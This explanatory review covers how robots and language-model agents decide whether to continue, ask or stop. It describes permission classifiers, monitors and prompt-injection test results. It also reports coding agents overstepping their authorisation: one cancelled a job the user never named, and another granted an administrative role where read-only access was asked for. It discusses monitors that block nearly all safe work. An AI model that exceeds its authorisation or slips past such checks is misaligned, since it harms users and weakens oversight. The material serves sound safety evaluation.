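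The guarantee also counts all failures equally towards the 15 percent, however serious they are. When the right option is missing from the set, the robot may ask, and the person can halt it with some loss of time. But if the only option left is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking and might start a fire.

### Knowing what the user wants, and knowing what is safe

KnowNo's kitchen tests included potentially unsafe actions, and the plastic bowl was labelled as the correct choice. The robot could learn about safety from these examples, but only about dangers the person labelling them had thought of. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. If the camera software mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, the model may confidently choose the wrong bowl.

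Suppose the user says "the blue bowl". The robot is 98 percent sure which bowl that is, but there is a 10 percent chance that the bowl is metal, which would make the action unsafe. The robot's set of possible meanings contains only that bowl, so it goes ahead without asking. Asking "Do you mean the blue bowl?" would not help, because the user would truthfully say yes and the chance of metal would still be 10 percent. The robot needs to ask whether the bowl is metal, or test it with a sensor. A robot therefore needs separate estimates of what the user wants and of what could go wrong, and reducing uncertainty about the second may require asking a different question or a different person.

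*LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. This can rule out a request for an object that isn't there. But a feasible action can still be unsafe, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave, so the robot also needs a separate estimate of safety.

Measures of uncertainty about goals have the same gap. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot works out which dish a person is preparing and asks only if its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask again too soon.

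With two possible goals at 95 and 5 percent, the entropy is about 29 percent of its maximum, whether the goals are oatmeal and a parfait or a plastic bowl and a metal one. A 5 percent chance of a mistake hardly justifies a question about breakfast but probably justifies one about the bowl, and a rule that leaves out the consequences can't distinguish the two cases. The cooling-off period also makes sense for preferences, but a robot that has just asked about breakfast should still be able to ask about the metal bowl.

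Competence-aware systems also blur the distinction, because people override robots for many reasons. In the 2022 article, one simulated supervisor gives in to social pressure and takes control when a car is waiting behind, even if the robot was right to wait for oncoming traffic. The robot learns to hand over control in these situations, which may be the less safe choice.

A person may object to an action because of black ice that the robot's sensors can't detect. Basich and colleagues see an advantage in a robot that respects a limit without knowing the reason. For safety, a designer could have the person give a reason with each override, such as "dangerous" or "too slow", and let only the "too slow" limits relax easily.

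### New places and fewer questions

KnowNo's guarantee holds only for tasks that resemble the calibration examples. Suppose a robot moves to a new kitchen where 20 percent of the tasks involve unfamiliar objects, and the right option stays in the set for only half of those tasks. The share of all tasks where the set includes the right option falls from 85 percent to 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78 percent, and nothing in the method alerts the user. The robot could recalibrate, but labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

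In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) approach this problem with robust conformal prediction. Robust versions generally enlarge the prediction sets so that the guarantee still holds after a limited change in conditions. A robot that used these larger sets to decide when to ask would therefore ask more questions even where nothing had changed, and a change larger than the designers allowed for would still break the guarantee.

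*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. It scores each mission by its worst step, as KnowNo does, but it also trains the language model to produce smaller sets of options, whereas KnowNo uses the model as it is. Smaller sets save the person's time, but a small set may contain only a wrong option, so the designers still have to calibrate the model after training it.

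### People who approve without looking

All these methods can fail if the person doesn't pay attention. In the example with the nurse, asking was the best choice when the probability of an injury, p, was between about 0.6 and 4.1 percent. If the nurse looks at only half the requests and approves the rest, asking beats acting at once only when p is above about 1.2 percent, and it beats refusing only when p is below about 0.9 percent. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the robot should never ask. The nurse has to look at about 60 percent of the requests for there to be any level of risk at which asking is the best choice.

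An inattentive supervisor is an even bigger problem for a competence-aware system, because someone who approves everything gives perfectly consistent feedback. In the 2022 tests, a simulated supervisor let the car drive unsupervised once the predicted chance of an override was below 15 percent for navigation and 5 percent for overtaking. A supervisor asleep in the driving seat would never override the car, so the predicted chance would fall below both thresholds. The system would then count the lack of overrides as evidence of the car's competence.

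Gated exploration doesn't prevent this, because the same person grants permission. Basich and colleagues assume the supervisor understands the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform. Their tests of unreliable feedback used random errors, which tend to average out over many responses, whereas a habit of approving pushes every estimate in the same direction.

Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, acknowledge that the original model treats the person as a "stationary black box oracle". Their version adds the operator's condition to the state, so the robot can predict different responses when the operator is busy, tired or on a bad connection. The robot can also plan its actions so that it needs help when a suitable operator is free, which matters if many robots share a few operators, as Waymo's cars did during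 the San Francisco blackout.

In a simulated drone mission to photograph four places, the new version reduced the burden on operators from 143.7 to 24.35 compared with the original. Its mission score fell from 260 to 213, but the total after subtracting the burden rose from 116 to 188. The drone therefore did work that people would have done better, which is worthwhile for photographs but might not be for a dangerous manoeuvre. The method also assumes that the robot always knows the operator's condition. A program can detect that an operator is on another call, but it can't easily detect that an operator has stopped reading the requests.

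KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer faithfully, and Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. Their kitchen robot asked for help in 67 percent of its tasks. If people chose the wrong option one time in ten, their errors could cause up to about 7 percent of tasks to fail, in addition to the 13 percent where the plan was already wrong. Choosing between two bowls at least requires the person to read the options, which approving a request does not.

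A person may also give a wrong answer because the robot worded its question poorly. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) examines how people with different knowledge of the scene or the robot's interface respond to the same request. It describes earlier work by Tellex and colleagues in which a robot chose the wording most likely to make the listener do the right thing. If there are four table legs on the floor, for example, a listener asked for "the table leg" won't know which one the robot means.

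*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* deals with bad answers most directly, because its formula includes the probability of a wrong answer, though someone still has to measure it. A hospital could do this by occasionally sending the nurse a request that a careful person would reject, with the robot parked so that a careless approval does no harm. The same test would suit approval prompts in software agents.

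The probability may also change with the number of requests. Pilots seem to respond more readily to a system that gives fewer nuisance alerts, and a nurse who gets 50 requests a shift will probably look at each one less carefully than one who gets five. If so, a robot deciding whether to ask a question should also consider how much attention it will take away from later ones. For actions that could seriously injure someone, the robot should keep its safety filter running after a person approves, so that a careless yes can't authorise an action that the filter would block.

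## Software agents built on language models: continue, ask or stop

People also approve requests from software agents carelessly, because an agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day. A software agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or an email account. Before each call, the system can allow it, ask the user or block it. The hospital robot had similar choices at the door, but software agents lack much of what helps a robot choose.

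### When the action is a command

A drone's safety filter can simulate the next few seconds because physics limits where the drone can go. A software agent has no comparable model for predicting what a command will do. The command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of a customer database. The agent's set of possible actions is also open-ended, since it can write a new program and run it a second later. ACAS X, by contrast, chooses from a short list of advisories, so its designers could calculate the expected penalty for each one in advance.

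Safety also depends on what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to somebody else. The same command would have been fine if the user had named that job. The system therefore has to infer what the user meant, often from a few short messages.

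Without a model of the consequences, designers rely heavily on two properties of an action. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it, and scope is whether it stays within what the user allowed the agent to affect. Reversibility matters because it determines the size of the loss from a mistake. Suppose asking takes 1 unit of the user's work and always produces the right answer. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss is more than 1. If a bad edit takes 20 units to undo, the agent should ask when the probability is above 5 percent. If a bad deletion destroys 20,000 units of work, it should ask when the probability is above 0.005 percent.

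Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval methods for coding agents in a setup that rolls back any command the approver blocks and gives the agent the reason. Rollback can restore files but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

Scope matters even when an action is easy to undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an undated incident inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch. An administrator could have withdrawn the role in a moment, but until then its holder could have changed or deleted almost anything in the account.

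Fixed rules can't fully define scope. Claude Code users can write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md and separately set permission rules that block matching commands. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that, by a strict standard, only 4.4 percent of the security rules in such files have a matching built-in control. A permission rule can block a named command or folder, but it can't enforce an instruction such as "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect file contents. Developers have therefore started using language models to judge other models' actions.

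### How coding agents check permissions

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each command or file change. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with three tiers of checks:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that match narrow rules set by the user.
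2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. A classifier, which is a language model with instructions for judging actions, examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier has two stages. The fast stage outputs yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the slow stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

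| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

This arrangement reserves the slow reasoning for cases where it can prevent a needless block. The slow stage clears about 95 percent of the fast stage's false alarms. But it also allows about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the fast stage correctly flagged, and it can't catch the ones the fast stage missed, because those never reach it. The 17 percent figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

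In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier starts with more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action, since a clear instruction can outweigh a block rule. Anthropic has since added hard denies, which act as constraints. The classifier is designed never to approve the actions they cover, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

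When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Ending the session at the first block would be impractical because, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55 percent chance of at least one false block, assuming errors are independent.

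Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers worked on a test project with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own code.

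Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work, and because a language model graded the sessions.

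By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a different first check: a sandbox, which is an isolated workspace with limited access to files and the network. Most actions inside it need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve actions that are low-risk, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests and that sessions stop for a person about 200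 times less often than under manual approval. These figures measure convenience, not how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios in which outside content contained malicious instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Without auto mode or the reviewer, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time against the latest Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the Claude models' protection therefore came from the models themselves, and the test provides clearer evidence for the value of OpenAI's reviewer than for that of Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

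### StepSafe: when to continue, ask or stop

A permission check tests whether an action is acceptable now. In a long task, risk can build up over several steps that each look harmless, so a monitor also has to decide when to step in. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to make that decision.

Before each action, StepSafe receives the task, the access policy, a record of earlier steps and the proposed action. It writes a short explanation and gives one of three verdicts. Continue lets the action run, Ask pauses the task for a clarifying question, and Stop blocks the action. The verdict also includes a risk score from 0 to 100, the type of violation and the earliest evidence for it.

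Suppose an office agent has to send a sales report to an outside auditor, and company policy forbids sharing customers' addresses. The agent does the following:

1. It reads the sales figures.
2. It looks up the customers' addresses, which it may read.
3. It copies the addresses into the auditor's report.
4. It schedules the report for sending.
5. It sends the report.

Step 3 is the signal, the first action that makes the risk visible. Step 4 is the boundary, where the agent commits to breaking the policy. Step 5 is the last preventable step, because nobody can take back the addresses afterwards. Intervening at step 2 would be too early, since the agent might only need the addresses to count sales by region.

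During training, the reward for each verdict depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary (step 3) | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with time left (step 4) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the boundary, with time left | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step (step 5) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

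The training program replays each recorded run eight times and compares the monitor's responses at the same step. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses at that step. Suppose four responses at step 3 are Ask, Stop, Continue and Continue, with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −1. The advantage of Ask is 1 − (0.5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1.5. Stop gets about 0.83 and each Continue about −1.17. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

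A single reward for the whole run would work less well, because a monitor that missed the violation at step 5 would also be penalized for correctly allowing step 1. Routine steps also greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so the method gives each group half of the total weight in training.

A second part of the method trains the explanations. The model acts as its own teacher by reassessing its words when given the correct label. On safe steps, the teacher also receives rules that the monitor wrote about its false alarms, such as when a suspicious transfer is acceptable. The program keeps a rule only if the rule marks as safe at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the known violations used to test it.

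Gu and colleagues took the training data from existing collections of agent runs and labelled them step by step with an OpenAI model. They also generated 512 new unsafe runs, each paired with a safe one. The two runs in each pair are identical up to the boundary, then differ in one detail, such as the recipient or a permission. The monitor can tell them apart only by judging the critical action.

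Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of the monitor, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. The combined score, J, is the share of unsafe runs the monitor flags plus the share of safe runs it does not flag, minus 1. The table multiplies J by 100, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect monitor scores 100.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted | J |
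|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% | 64.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion | 21.7% | 25.2% | 54.4 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion | 27.6% | 20.0% | 53.0 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% | 46.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% | 30.8 |
| StepSafe's 4-billion base model, untrained | 33.3% | 35.9% | 28.5 |

StepSafe has the best combined score among the openly available monitors, but all four commercial models that Gu and colleagues tested scored higher. Two of those four, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, are not in the table and scored 57.6 and 55.7. ShieldAgent misses the fewest violations, but only because it flags almost everything.

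Even StepSafe's smaller version interrupts one safe run in five. Gu and colleagues can adjust this rate by changing the rewards, much as ACAS X's designers changed the penalty for an alert. Raising the reward for a correct Continue from 1 to 1.25 reduced needless interruptions from 20.0 to 15.7 percent of safe runs, but it increased the share of unsafe runs that the monitor failed to stop in time from 27.6 to 32.4 percent.

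On unsafe runs, the smaller version first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7 percent of cases and one action earlier in 29.4 percent. It intervened two or more actions early in 19.5 percent, and too late or not at all in 21.3 percent. An early stop still prevents the harm, but it may have been made for the wrong reason. The timing measure counts it as a success either way, so it may overstate how well the monitor recognises violations.

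Most of the improvement came from imitating labelled examples, the simplest part of the training, which raised J from 28.5 to 46.2. The stage-based rewards then raised it to 51.9, and self-teaching raised it to 53.0. This last gain was only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. Self-teaching had a clearer effect on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same tasks, where it raised the share of pairs the monitor judged correctly from 68.2 to 75.5 percent.

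The tests used recordings, so nobody answered the monitor's questions, and no agent changed its plan after a block. The scoring treats Ask as an intervention if the risk score is at least 50 and as permission otherwise. The results therefore can't show whether asking works better than stopping, and that possible advantage is the main reason for having a third verdict. A run counts as undisturbed if the monitor raises no alarm, whether or not the agent finished the task. Language models produced and checked the step labels, but J uses only the benchmarks' original labels.

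### When the rules conflict

StepSafe judges actions against a policy, but sometimes every available action breaks a rule, as when a user tells an agent to free disk space immediately but delete nothing. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) ask what an agent would need to know to handle conflicts that its designers didn't foresee.

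They propose a five-step process. The agent recognises that the conflict is new, identifies its type, looks for relevant information, compares courses of action, and carries one out while checking that it resolves the conflict. The type of conflict determines which remedies can help. In one scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and an autonomous patrol ship can reach only one in time. Ranking the rules doesn't help it choose, because the same duty to protect applies to all four. The patrol ship needs other information, such as the distance to each merchant ship and the probable ransom.

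Jones and colleagues simulated this scenario 1,000 times. Protecting the ship where intervention would avoid the most expected ransom worked better than protecting the closest or the most valuable one. They then added a memo reporting that more merchants could defend themselves with water cannons. A strategy that didn't use the memo sometimes protected ships that didn't need help. The patrol ship also has to judge the source, since a memo from command deserves more trust than a social media post. A software agent likewise has to judge the source of instructions it finds in a web page.

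In another scenario, a sailor is lost overboard while the ship has an urgent order to return to port with limited fuel. A strategy that weighs the rescue against the return sometimes sends the ship back to port after it has spotted the sailor. Jones and colleagues consider this unacceptable, because people treat rescue as a duty once they have found someone. A rule that the ship must never leave a sailor it can see performed almost as well overall.

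Sometimes a new action removes the conflict. If the ship must choose between chasing pirates and inspecting a drifting object, it can send a drone to mark the object with a beacon and return later. Jones and colleagues describe this case without testing it. The software agent with the full disk could similarly move files to other storage.

In the simulations, the extra information improved decisions when a strategy used it. The researchers wrote the strategies and supplied the facts, so the results don't show that an agent can find the right information by itself. The study also didn't test any language-model agents or measure what people would decide in the same situations.

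### Regret thresholds set in advance

Jones and colleagues leave the difficult judgement to the agent during operation. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, instead have engineers set the limits before deployment. Their system calculates an index from its interaction logs:

index = P × S / T, up to a maximum of 1

P grows exponentially with the number of recent prompts to the user. S combines the user's response time and the rate at which they refuse or abandon requests. T represents the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls as the index rises. With the standard settings, the system can operate routinely while the index is below 0.6, unless a sensor reports something unexpected. At 0.6 or above, it must interrupt the task or switch to a fail-safe mode, and at 0.8 or above it must hand over to a person.

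In the paper's example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5, which gives S = 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, P is 0.135 and T is 0.8, so the index is 0.27. After five unanswered prompts, P is 0.212 and T is 0.6, so the index is 0.56. One more prompt would raise the index above 0.6 even if trust (T) stayed the same.

Regret usually means the difference between what happened and what a better choice would have achieved. Engineers consider such alternatives when they design the system, but the formula doesn't include that comparison. It mainly measures friction with the user, which may be a poor guide to danger because an agent can delete a database without any earlier friction.

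Almohammadi and colleagues tested the index in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps. When the sensors froze, the system had no silent failures, whereas a sensor-only version failed silently in 96 percent of runs. The simulation's design partly explains this result. Friction has a 0.7 probability at every step, so the index soon rises, while a frozen sensor gives the sensor-only version nothing to detect. The reported false-alarm rate of zero is also weak evidence, because an alarm counts as false only if the index was below its own threshold.

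The researchers then applied the rule to recorded responses to 208 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. The share of tasks refused or blocked rose from 84.1 to 90.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5 to 100 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. The other five models refused less than 7 percent of the tasks, and the rule changed their results by less than one percentage point. The paper's text and table differ on how the researchers graded GPT-OSS-120B.

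The rule can't prevent harm that happens before the index reaches the threshold. In this test, the researchers replaced the user's response time with a severity weight for each category of harm, 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. With these weights and no refusals or abandoned requests, the index passes 0.6 at the second step of a cybercrime task but only at the seventh step of a copyright task. An agent that completes a copyright violation in five steps would not trigger the rule. The researchers also gave the rule the category of harm in advance and reported no results for harmless tasks, so the test can't show how often the rule would block useful work.

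### Can a model judge its own actions?

Thresholds set in advance don't depend on the agent's judgement, but they leave out much of what a language model can understand about a command. The simplest way to use that understanding is to have the agent review its own plan before acting. But whatever led the model to propose a bad action may also lead it to approve it. If an agent plans to delete a shared folder because it wrongly assumes the folder is its own, it will probably make the same assumption when it reviews the plan. The hospital robot had the same problem when two of its checks used the same camera.

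Gu and colleagues found some evidence that a model often repeats its errors when it judges the same step again. They sampled eight verdicts from an early version of their monitor at each of 4,111 steps, and all eight were wrong at 5.0 percent of the steps. If each verdict had independently had a 50 percent chance of being wrong, all eight would have been wrong at only about 0.4 percent. Asking the same model again, or taking a majority vote, would therefore leave many of its errors in place. The monitor was judging recorded actions, so the test doesn't measure how often agents approve their own mistakes.

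A separate judge can help because it can work from different information. The classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This keeps both the agent's rationale for a bad action and text from a malicious web page from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. It missed the fewest of these cases when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

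Because of this restriction, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up. The classifier also runs on one of Anthropic's own models, so it may share the agent's errors because of similar training. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, raises the same concern about OpenAI's reviewer and points to data in which code reviewers left fewer comments when they came from the same product as the code's author. This is weak evidence of shared errors, since fewer comments could also mean better code.

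Using a judge from another developer might reduce the overlap. *Shall We Approve?* ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so this is technically possible. But even a person's errors may overlap with a model's. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people rejected about 15 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

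A judge also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that actions it rates as 10 percent risky turn out badly about 10 percent of the time. Otherwise, a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is will lead to wrong decisions. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a language model estimated the chance that a code change was good and ordinary program code applied the threshold. If accepting a bad change is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the program should accept only changes with more than a 10/11 (about 91 percent) chance of being good. At that threshold, every version of the system rejected every change. This was safe but useless, because the model couldn't separate good changes from bad ones well enough to justify accepting any.

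In the StepSafe results, ShieldAgent interrupted 65.3 percent of the safe runs and Claude Sonnet 5 interrupted 11.5 percent of them, so designers would have to set the threshold separately for each judge. Gu and colleagues report how often verdicts are right, but not whether StepSafe's risk scores match the actual frequency of violations.

A single risk score also combines how much damage an action could do with whether the user agreed to it. Most of auto mode's misses came from misjudging consent. A judge that assessed damage and consent separately could ask the user when an action was dangerous and consent was unclear, even if the overall risk score was moderate.

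A sandbox without network access stops an agent from sending data outside, even if both the agent and its judge classify the transfer as safe. A hard deny, by contrast, works only if the classifier recognises that the action would send data outside. The sandbox also blocks legitimate transfers, so designers have to decide which tasks can do without the network.

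## How these systems are evaluated, and how the cases compare

A sandbox without network access prevents some harm and blocks some useful work, so designers have to measure both to know whether the sandbox is worthwhile. The same is true of a rover's safety processes or an aircraft's collision alerts.

### What to measure together

An evaluation should record how often harm occurs and how severe it is, how much the safety component hinders the task, whether its risk estimates are accurate, and how much time and computing the checks use. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

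Harm is the hardest to measure because it is usually rare. Müller, Jung and colleagues reviewed 40 approaches published between 2016 and April 2020 in *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, and found that researchers can usually estimate the probability of harm only indirectly. For vehicles, the most common substitute was distance to obstacles, which 55 percent of the approaches used. But average distance can mislead. A robot that always passes people at half a metre scores worse than one that usually keeps two metres away but hits somebody once in a thousand trips. Evaluations also need to record severity separately, because counting ten scraped walls and one broken hip as eleven incidents treats them as equally serious.

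Delays, blocked actions, alerts and questions can all hinder the task. It is better to report them separately, because a minute of a robot's time and a minute of a nurse's time have different values.

To test calibration, engineers group actions with similar predicted risks and count how many turn out to be harmful. If a robot rates 10,000 actions at 0.1 percent risk each, about 10 should cause harm. If 40 do, a chance constraint set at 0.1 percent is allowing a risk of 0.4 percent. Good calibration isn't enough, because a program that gave every action the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones.

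Checks also take time. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a small language model that decides whether a software agent should execute an action, ask the user or refuse. The model takes 1.57 seconds per step, which adds 42 percent to the 3.75 seconds the agent needs. A simpler safety model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, takes 0.15 seconds but returns only "safe" or "unsafe", without a reason or a question for the user. The slower check is probably fast enough for an office agent but not for a car in traffic. Checking can also use energy. Lin and colleagues point out that a drone has to work against gravity even while it computes.

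### Why a single score misleads

Gu and colleagues rank their monitors for software agents by J, a score that is higher when a monitor flags unsafe runs and leaves safe ones alone. ShieldAgent and SafePred have almost the same J, at 30.8 and 30.1, but they make different errors. ShieldAgent fails to stop 4.7 percent of unsafe runs in time and interrupts 65.3 percent of safe ones, while SafePred misses 36.1 percent and interrupts 34.8 percent. A bank might tolerate ShieldAgent's interruptions on large transfers, but people drafting memos probably wouldn't.

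Every test also needs two baselines, both of which have a J of zero: the same system with no safety component, and one that always stops. The first is needed because a low harm rate may only mean that the task was easy or that the underlying system was already careful. In the staged attacks on coding agents, for instance, almost all attacks on the latest Claude models failed even without auto mode. The second is needed because a system can also have a low harm rate if it hardly does anything.

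Evaluations need to count harms even for a system that always stops, because stopping can be dangerous. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard for an indoor robot, and adds that a car stopping unnecessarily at a roundabout could cause a rear-end collision.

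Most safety components have a threshold that designers can move between these two extremes. Plotting harm against task cost at each threshold gives a curve, which shows what a system can do at any level of caution. Here are three points on the curves of two invented filters:

| Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions filter A allows | Harmful actions filter B allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 25% |
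| 5% | 15% | 18% |
| 20% | 2% | 12% |

Filter A's best J is 80, compared with 77 for filter B. But filter B is clearly better if at most 1 percent of harmless actions can be blocked. If up to 20 percent can be blocked, filter A allows only a sixth as many harmful actions as filter B.

Chen and colleagues draw such a curve for Safety Sentry, plotting how often it asks when it should execute against how often it executes when it should ask. At the threshold where the sum of the two rates is lowest, both are about 5 percent. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, asks needlessly only 3.7 percent of the time, but it executes 57.8 percent of the actions it should ask about. For each of the 18 other models in the comparison, Safety Sentry has some threshold at which it does better on both measures.

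That comparison somewhat favours Safety Sentry, because Chen and colleagues trained it on examples labelled in the same way as the test, and the other models had no such training. The other models also appear as single points because the researchers couldn't vary their thresholds. People agreed with 92 percent of the test labels, so small differences between models may reflect the labels.

Adding the two rates treats a needless question as just as bad as a missed one, so the threshold with the lowest sum is not necessarily the right one to use. Among three services Chen and colleagues examined, the lowest-sum threshold ranged from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for a password store. The password store's owner might want a higher threshold still. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the operator.

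### When harmful actions are rare

These curves use percentages of harmful and harmless actions, so they don't show how many of each there are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions, it produces:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 90 | 10 |
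| 99,900 harmless actions | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only about 4 percent of the alarms are real. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all the alarms would take a person over 17 hours, or nearly 12 minutes for each harmful action caught. That may be a good use of time if the action would have wiped a customer database, but after twenty false alarms in a row the reviewer may stop reading carefully. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent. A slow second stage that clears false alarms, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can therefore be worthwhile even if it lets a few more harmful actions through.

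This problem tends not to show up in tests because researchers fill test sets with dangerous cases. In Safety Sentry's test set, refusal is the right answer for 27.7 percent of the actions. If 28 percent of actions were harmful, about 95 percent of the alarms from the checker in the table would be correct, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate. Designers should therefore recalculate the number of alarms for the rate of harm they expect in real use.

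### How many clean trials a claim needs

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this probability 5 percent. For small p, that gives

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. To claim a rate below one in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so they need roughly 470,000 trials in total.

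A hospital robot that passes 100 doors a day would take more than eight years to complete 300,000 passages. Ten robots could do it in 10 months if nobody changed their software. After an update, the earlier trials count only if the engineers can show that the tested behaviour is unchanged. This kind of testing is impractical for aircraft. Jets have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, so demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take almost 2 billion flight hours without a collision.

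The trials must also be independent. Suppose engineers run 300 simulated scenarios 1,000 times each, and the result hardly changes between repeats of the same scenario. They have 300,000 runs but only about 300 independent trials, which support a bound of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 100,000. The scenarios must also be a fair sample of the situations the robot will meet in operation.

### Simulation, field trials and the search for rare failures

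Field trials test the real machine in the real world, but they cover few situations and can put people at risk. Simulation can cover many more situations, including dangerous ones, and can start before the machine exists, but its results are only as good as its model of the world. Hawkins and colleagues describe a compromise in which real components supply inputs to the simulation, so the test includes, for example, the noise from a real camera.

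Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system always has some property, so it covers every case within that model. But the proof may not apply to the real system if the model leaves something out. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise caution with formal methods for autonomous systems and say developers should combine them with testing.

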